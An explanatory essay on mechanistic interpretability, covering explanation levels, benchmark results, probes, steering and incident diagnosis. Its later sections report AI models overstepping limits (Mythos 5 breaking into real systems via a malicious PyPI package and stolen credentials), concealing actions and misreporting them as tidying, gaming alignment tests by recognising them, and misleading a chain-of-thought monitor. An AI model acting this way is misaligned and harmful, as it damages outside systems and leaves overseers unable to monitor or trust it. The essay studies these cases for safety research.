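A high-level explanation can stay the same even when the list of components changes. "Find where this sequence occurred before and copy what came next" appears to fit all of Makou and colleagues' circuits, although a second search returned many different connections. If two searches find different connections, a reviewer shouldn't reject the algorithm or treat the difference as evidence of two algorithms. Mahale's statements are short, but they describe where a computation happens rather than its steps, so they don't test this kind of stability.

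The algorithm may still not be unique, since two different algorithms fitted the XOR network perfectly. A more abstract description can also be stable only because it omits the details on which the algorithms differ, as "add the angles" does for the Clock and Pizza algorithms.

One reply is to accept several explanations if each can be used to predict and control the network well. Méloux and colleagues compare this with classical mechanics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations describe the world differently but make the same predictions. This is reasonable as long as the explanations agree on everything the reader needs to predict.

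Another reply is to add constraints. Researchers already restrict how an algorithm may map onto activations, since an unrestricted map can make almost any algorithm fit. They could also prefer the simplest explanation, but in the XOR experiments simplicity didn't single one out. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends such restrictions mainly for methods that only predict, such as probes. For networks with several routes to the same answer, the paper recommends a wider range of interventions. Asking fewer questions can't narrow the choice, because every explanation that passed the longer test would also pass the shorter one.

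Researchers can also be more open about what remains undecided. *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (2026) asks them to state assumptions such as "this circuit contains every route to the answer". *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* asks them to report every explanation that fits the evidence instead of choosing one. A reviewer can then look for a prediction on which those explanations differ and ask for an experiment that tests it.

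### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

Mueller and colleagues' benchmark scores both levels of explanation on the same tasks. One track tests methods for finding circuits. It measures faithfulness at a range of circuit sizes and calculates the area between the resulting curve and 1, so 0 is a perfect score. The other track tests how well a method can locate a variable from a proposed algorithm, using IIA. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B:

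| Task | Best circuit score (random circuits) | Variable | IIA of DAS, average over layers (best layer) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple multiple choice | 0.09 (0.74) | Position of the right option | 77% (91%) |
| Easy school science questions | 0.11 (0.74) | Position of the right option | 74% (84%) |
| Arithmetic | 0.00 (0.75) | The carried 1, in addition | 54% (65%) |

Arithmetic has the best circuit score and the worst IIA. Researchers can find connections that are enough for addition and subtraction, but the evidence that the model carries a 1 is weak. Mueller and colleagues suggest that the model may have no carry variable, or may represent it in a way that DAS can't find. The attribution graphs for Claude 3.5 Haiku make the first possibility plausible, since that model added by parallel paths. A low IIA therefore doesn't show whether the method failed or the proposed algorithm is wrong.

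The benchmark also compares the units that researchers use to locate a variable. DAS learns its directions from the proposed algorithm. The other methods start with ready-made units and learn only which of them to swap. The "neurons" here are the individual numbers in the residual stream, not the MLP neurons in Cammarata's essay. Again for Llama 3.1 8B, the average IIA over layers was:

| Units | Position of the right option | Carried 1 | Country of a city |
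|---|---|---|---|
| Directions learned by DAS | 77% | 54% | 58% |
| Neurons | 66% | 47% | 53% |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 58% | 38% | 50% |
| Principal components | 53% | 37% | 48% |
| The whole activation | 46% | 35% | 47% |

DAS has an advantage because it trains its directions for exactly this test. The comparison between features and neurons is fairer, and the features did worse. This result counts against using these dictionaries to locate a variable that someone has already named, but it doesn't show whether features help researchers discover variables nobody has thought of.

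*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports later entries. One team added nonlinear functions to DAS and raised the average IIA for a city's country from 58% to 70%. The version the team tried on the carried 1 brought no improvement. Arad and colleagues warn that such flexible methods may learn the variable themselves instead of finding it in the model.

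*Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, September 2026) reported the top score on the circuit track, 5.6 compared with 1.95 for the runner-up. The method learns a single ranking of components by training on circuits of many sizes at once. The leaderboard score is the area under the faithfulness curve, so an average of 5.6 means the circuits favour the right answer far more strongly than the whole model does. This is useful for finding components that help with a task, but a circuit that explains the model's behaviour should score close to 1. The paper also points out that a random ranking scores about 0.25 because the largest circuits contain most of the model. It proposes another score, compactness, which counts how often the right answer comes out ahead and gives small circuits more weight.

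### Reviewing an invented claim

Suppose a team claims that a language model completes "The capital of the state containing X is", where X is a city, by finding the state and then looking up its capital. They used 40 states to learn a subspace that represents the state at the position of the city's name, and they list 30 components that carry out the process. All the numbers here are invented.

| Test | Result | Comparison |
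|---|---|---|
| New cities that the model places in the wrong state | It names that wrong state's capital for 45 of 60 | About 1 of 60 if it chose a wrong capital at random |
| Swaps among the 10 unused states | 63 of 90 give the predicted capital | 1 of 90 for a random subspace |
| The same swaps when the prompt asks for the state's largest city | 57 of 90 give the predicted city | 0 of 90 if the subspace held only the finished capital |
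| Swaps in the last few layers | 5 of 90 change the answer | Many more if the model only added up scores |
| Faithfulness | 3.4 / 4.0 = 0.85 | 0.02 for random circuits of the same size |
| Score after disabling the state components | 0.2 in the circuit, 1.8 in the whole model | Equal if the circuit were complete |
| Minimality | 26 of 30 components matter | 30 of 30 if the circuit were minimal |
| Feature groups from an attribution graph | 59 of 90 swaps work, with 30% of components shared | 63 of 90 for the team's subspace |

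The model clearly uses the state, since neither a memorised table nor a stored final answer could explain the results of the swaps. But the 70% success rate is uncertain, because the 90 swaps reuse the same ten states and so are not independent.

In the completeness test, the whole model keeps 45% of its score with the state components disabled, so it must have another way to find the capital, which the explanation misses. The reviewer asks for separate results by city size. The model still names the right capital for 70% of large cities but only 10% of small towns, probably because it has memorised the capitals that go with well-known cities.

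The reviewer should reject the claim as written and accept a narrower one: for small towns, the model usually finds the state and uses it to produce the capital, but for large cities it often has another way to produce the capital. The team should present its 30 components as one set that works, since four of them seem unnecessary and the second method found a mostly different set.

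## Choosing a level of explanation for a purpose

The narrower claim about small towns would help someone who wants to know how a model finds capitals, but not a company that wants an alert when a user plans something harmful. The company needs one reliable score per message and doesn't need a description of the model's algorithm or a list of its components.

### Monitoring a known property

If someone knows in advance which property they want to detect, the simplest method may be the best. Google DeepMind's interpretability team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, and tested them on detecting harmful intent in users' messages. The team compared a sparse probe, which uses only a few of the autoencoder's features, with a linear probe, which uses the whole activation.

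The team had predicted that the sparse probe would cope better with unfamiliar kinds of input, because an interpretable classifier ought to be more robust. The team writes in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) that this seems to have been mostly false. *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (Hendrycks and Hiscott, AI Frontiers, 2025) reports that the autoencoders did worse than the simple baseline at detecting harmful intent. In March 2025 the team announced that it was giving this line of work a lower priority.

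A little algebra shows how features can lose. If $b$ is the autoencoder's constant and $e$ is what it fails to reconstruct, the score from a linear probe with direction $w$ is

$$w \cdot x = w \cdot b + \sum_i f_i\,(w \cdot d_i) + w \cdot e$$

A probe that uses only five features keeps five terms of the sum and drops the rest, including the error term. Suppose, with invented numbers, that harmful intent raises the full score by 10, with 5 coming from the five best features, 3 from hundreds of others and 2 from the error term. The sparse probe captures half of that increase. Larger weights on its five features would strengthen the signal, but would also amplify whatever else those features respond to.

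Both probes are cheap to run. The sparse one costs more to set up, because somebody has to train the dictionary first.

Features, unlike probes, can flag things nobody thought to label. *White-Box Interpretability*, a digest of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes an automated pipeline that picked out training transcripts in which a feature reached its 99th percentile. Some of these contained strategic manipulation or attempts to bypass security. In one, a feature labelled "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" was active as the model proposed emptying some files instead of deleting them. A high percentile only means the activation was unusual, so somebody still has to read the transcript.

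Another way to monitor a model is to read its chain of thought, but the chain of thought can badly mislead the monitor. In 2026 Anthropic tested whether its monitors would have caught Claude Mythos 5 attacking real computer systems, an incident described below. One monitor flagged about 1% of the model's actions when given the chain of thought, and about 50% when given only the actions and their results, according to noze's *Anthropic corrects the diagnosis on its cyber incidents*. The model had repeatedly written that its surroundings were simulated, and the monitor treated this as true.

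Some of the monitors Anthropic runs in production now use tools that translate activations into text, but Lindsey does not consider these tools reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

### Finding why a model misbehaved

In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into real systems during security exercises. According to the prompts, there was no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it open. In the worst case, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and one leaked credentials that the model used to enter a security company's database.

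Anthropic at first called this mainly an operational failure, because the model repeatedly described the internet as a simulation in its chain of thought. In September, Anthropic withdrew that diagnosis and blamed biased reasoning and recklessness.

Both diagnoses are high-level explanations that use the same variable, whether the model believes its surroundings are real. On the July account, the model weighed the evidence, wrongly concluded that it was in a simulation, and attacked because of that conclusion. On the September account, its pursuit of the task shaped how it interpreted the evidence. The two accounts predict different results if the evidence changes, so the researchers edited the transcripts and reran the models from the edited point.

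| Model | What the researchers did | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Made it clearer that the systems were real | It acknowledged possible harm more often but acted much as before |
| Mythos 5 | Gave unambiguous evidence that they were real | It stopped |
| Opus 4.7 | Added clues that nobody had authorised the attack | It attacked much less often |
| An internal research model | Reran the exercise from different points | It usually carried on, although in the original run it had stopped |

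This applies the logic of an intervention to text instead of activations. The belief had little influence on Mythos 5's action until the evidence became overwhelming. Authorisation mattered more for Opus 4.7, which had recognised the target as a real company.

The researchers also showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each tool output from the incident on its own. According to noze, the copies judged that 79% of the outputs came from real systems. During the incident, the model recognised that the outputs were real in 1% of its actions, attributed them to a simulation in 72% and ignored the question in 27%. Some of that gap may be reasonable, because the copies hadn't read a prompt saying there was no internet. The edited transcripts are better evidence, because in those the model had the full context and still carried on.

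Interpretability played a small part in this reversal. Anthropic says it relied mainly on examining what the model wrote and did, and that the evidence from activations only "weakly" suggested a mismatch between the model's statements and its internal state.

Examining the model's internals changed the interpretation of an earlier episode more clearly. Claude Mythos Preview had inserted code that gave it permission to edit something it shouldn't have had access to. It then removed the traces and described this as innocent tidying. As the news site Transformer reported in *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules*, features for "strategic manipulation" and "concealment" were active, and a tool that translates activations into text produced the phrase "cleanup to avoid detection". The researchers concluded that the model was hiding what it had done.

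Here features and a short description were enough, without an algorithm. But the case is weaker than it looks, because the insertion was visible in the transcript. A suspicious reader might have reached the same conclusion from the transcript alone, and so might the translator, without finding any such motive in the activation. Suppressing the "concealment" feature and checking whether the cleanup stopped would be a better test. The Russian reply from Claude Opus 4.6 is a stronger example of a useful readout, because it led Fraser-Taliente and colleagues to faulty training data that anyone could inspect.

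Internal readouts have mostly been good for suggesting hypotheses about motive, and more of the testing has relied on text interventions. These interventions take time because the runs lasted 10 to 34 hours each. Rerunning them also doesn't recreate the original environment exactly.

### Changing a behaviour

The best-known success here used a single direction in a model's activations. When Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour had dropped to 0%. The model had become better at recognising tests and was behaving well to pass them. Lindsey's team steered the model by subtracting a direction for "this is a test" from its activations, and misaligned behaviour rose to roughly 8%. A common way to find such a direction is to average the activations on texts that have the property and subtract the average on texts that don't.

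The researchers didn't need to know how the model recognises a test. Nanda (2025) uses the case in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* to argue that simple steering can beat more complicated methods. DeepMind's team also reports poor results from using sparse autoencoders for unlearning, which means removing particular knowledge from a model.

Steering has its own drawbacks. The 8% is not the true rate of misbehaviour, because the subtraction only partly removed the awareness and may have disturbed other things. Steering can also have side effects that are hard to predict. *White-Box Interpretability* reports that steering Mythos Preview with directions for positive emotions made it deliberate less and take more destructive actions.

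Understanding a network's mechanism in detail can sometimes guide a more precise change to it, as when Taufeeque and colleagues modified the Sokoban network. Nobody has such a detailed account of a large language model.

An alternative that takes less work than explaining a model is to train it differently. Anthropic found that adding training environments aimed at alignment reduced biased reasoning on a separate test. In a replica of the PyPI incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The two newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so the improvement may not carry over exactly to real systems.

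### Understanding how a capability works

A list of features isn't enough to explain how a network reasons, because the explanation has to describe a procedure. The accounts of clock arithmetic and Sokoban needed both levels, one to describe the steps and one to show where in the network they happen.

The work is slow, and it gets harder as models get larger. Hendrycks and Hiscott describe a 2023 study of Chinchilla, a DeepMind language model with 70 billion weights. After months of intensive work, the researchers found a group of components that seemed to carry out one task. When they changed the task's format slightly, those components did worse, so other parts of the model must also have been involved.

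A researcher who wants to predict how a capability will generalise may have to explain how the network reasons, even though this takes more work. A probe for harmful intent, for example, can show that its score has dropped on a new kind of message, but not why.

### Reverse engineering the whole network

The field's original ambition was much larger than any of these four jobs. In a 2021 passage that testingthewaters quotes, Elhage and colleagues wrote about recovering a transformer's computations much as a programmer turns a compiled program back into readable source code. They hoped this would explain existing safety problems, uncover new ones and perhaps anticipate those of models not yet built. No probe can anticipate problems in this way, because a probe is built to detect something its maker already knows about.

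Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, also wants to see inside AI systems, in part because people can't otherwise judge whether a system is sentient or may deserve rights. In April 2025 he hoped for something like an MRI scan for AI within five to ten years.

Some researchers who pursued the most ambitious version of interpretability have lost confidence in it. Wiblin, introducing an interview with Nanda, reports that Nanda considers it probably dead and sees no path to understanding deeply and reliably what AI systems are thinking. The limited success of attribution graphs gives this view some support, as does the number of connections left to interpret in even a one-layer model.

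Cammarata's case for readable neurons is the most direct response to this pessimism. Readable neurons would let researchers study the network itself and use AI agents to run experiments in bulk. That would make the network's parts easier to understand, but it would not necessarily make the procedure they carry out easier to understand.

### The pragmatic programmes

DeepMind's team announced its change of direction in December 2025. It now starts from a problem that matters for safety, picks a proxy task, which is an objective test of progress towards solving that problem, and tries simple methods first. Success on a good proxy task would make the researchers believe they had got closer to the real goal.

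The main argument for this is the team's experience with sparse autoencoders. They spent months improving the trade-off between accurate reconstruction and few active features, but couldn't say what a smaller reconstruction error meant for anything else. A perfect reconstruction would have been wonderful, but short of that, they were unsure how much error was too much. They learned far more by trying the features on practical tasks. They do not say that ambitious reverse engineering is useless or should stop.

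*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* objects that the measurable goal will push out the goal of understanding. Interpretability requires more resources than methods that don't look inside the model, but has to beat them on the same tests. The work that survives is then whatever scored best, even though it may not have produced understanding. A commenter on DeepMind's post made the related point that nobody could have worked out in advance how Newton's or Darwin's discoveries would change the world. Another replied that the vast majority of progress comes from smaller steps.

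The harmful-intent test clearly showed which detector to use, after months in which researchers had resolved little using reconstruction scores. But a feature may be a poor detector and still describe something the model computes, so the test provides little evidence about whether dictionaries are useful for understanding the model.

Anthropic's team moved in a similar direction a year later. Lindsey writes that the team had long aimed to understand a network's mechanisms fully by breaking it into interpretable components. It now concentrates on research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and on describing how models think at several levels of abstraction. Lindsey's reasons include the decline of written reasoning and incidents like the one on PyPI. Investigators of such incidents want to know what the model was thinking when it acted or which part of its context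 led to its decision. A complete map of the network would be an indirect way to find out.

This programme focuses on urgent questions, but urgency doesn't make its tools more reliable. In the PyPI investigation, the internal evidence was weak where it would have been most useful. Better tools may depend on slower work on what activations mean, which an 18-month horizon could discourage. Lindsey's update leaves some room for that work by including basic research on how models think and generalise.

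### Working from the top down

Representation engineering, introduced under that name in 2023, starts from patterns of activity across many neurons rather than from individual neurons or circuits. A researcher chooses a concept such as honesty, finds a direction for it, and reads, strengthens or weakens that direction. The steering of Sonnet 4.5 worked this way.

Hendrycks and Hiscott defend the approach by comparing neural networks with other complex systems. Meteorologists don't trace every molecule, and few psychologists try to explain a decision neuron by neuron. They also note that models often keep most of their behaviour after losing entire layers, and they take this as a sign that the organisation matters more than the parts. They list uses such as making models more honest, harder to attack and less able to help with dangerous tasks.

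The argument from removed layers is weaker than its proponents suggest. If other components take over from the missing ones, researchers have to examine components to find out which ones do. A direction can also change behaviour even if the network doesn't normally use it, as the dispute over subspace patching showed. And researchers have to think of a concept before they can look for its direction, which matters little when they are deliberately searching for dishonesty but a great deal when nobody has identified the problem yet.

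### Whether a short explanation exists

Hendrycks and Hiscott also make a more basic objection. The weights of a large model take up terabytes, and an explanation that a person can hold in mind perhaps a kilobyte, about a billion times less. If such a short description captured what the model does, they argue, engineers could probably have built a far simpler model. They cite Geoffrey Hinton, who argued in 2018 that if simple rules were enough to tell whether a picture contains a pedestrian, people would have solved the problem long ago.

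Their second step is that much of a model's size may go toward handling rare cases that no simple rule covers, and that these are often the dangerous ones. A short explanation that leaves them out could therefore be right most of the time but fail in the dangerous cases.

An explanation can describe a procedure without listing the knowledge it uses, just as a description of how to use a dictionary doesn't have to list the words. "Find the state, then find its capital" is a short procedure, even though it relies on facts about thousands of cities. A network's size alone is also weak evidence that its procedure is complicated, since the circular method for adding modulo 113 takes only three steps in a network that contains far more than three numbers.

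Another answer is that nobody needs to hold the whole explanation in mind. Programmers maintain software with millions of lines by reading the part they need. But people designed that software in separable pieces, and training doesn't guarantee that a network will have such pieces.

Neither answer deals fully with the rare cases. Claude's way of adding is messier than the school method, and a process that recognises malicious requests may be much messier still. If so, a researcher may only be able to explain particular decisions, or give a general rule and say how often it is wrong.

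### Does a high-level explanation count as mechanistic?

Some of these disputes are partly about what to call "mechanistic interpretability". Ayonrinde and Jaburi define it by the kind of explanation it produces. The explanation must be model-level, meaning it concerns the network itself and not the larger system around it; ontic, meaning it refers to things really present in the network; causal-mechanistic, meaning it traces how one step brings about the next; and falsifiable.

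None of these conditions requires small parts. The two-step account of the Dallas prompt qualifies if it identifies where the network represents Texas and if swapping in another state changes the answer as predicted. If it doesn't identify a location, it is only a hypothesis about a mechanism. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) describes the field's aim as uncovering causal mechanisms, and a mechanism can have large parts.

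A probe's success at detecting harmful intent is not an explanation, because it doesn't identify a cause. A steering vector comes closer, since it changes what the model does, but it leaves out the steps between the direction and the behaviour. The account of Mythos 5 as a biased reasoner is causal and could be refuted, but it rests mainly on changes to the text, so it doesn't yet explain what inside the network produced the bias.

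DeepMind's team accepts that its broader programme is not really mechanistic interpretability, and thinks the label doesn't matter. That seems right for choosing a research project, but readers of the results still need to know which kind of explanation they are getting. Otherwise, someone who learns that steering reduced test awareness in Sonnet 4.5 may assume that the researchers found out how the model recognises a test.
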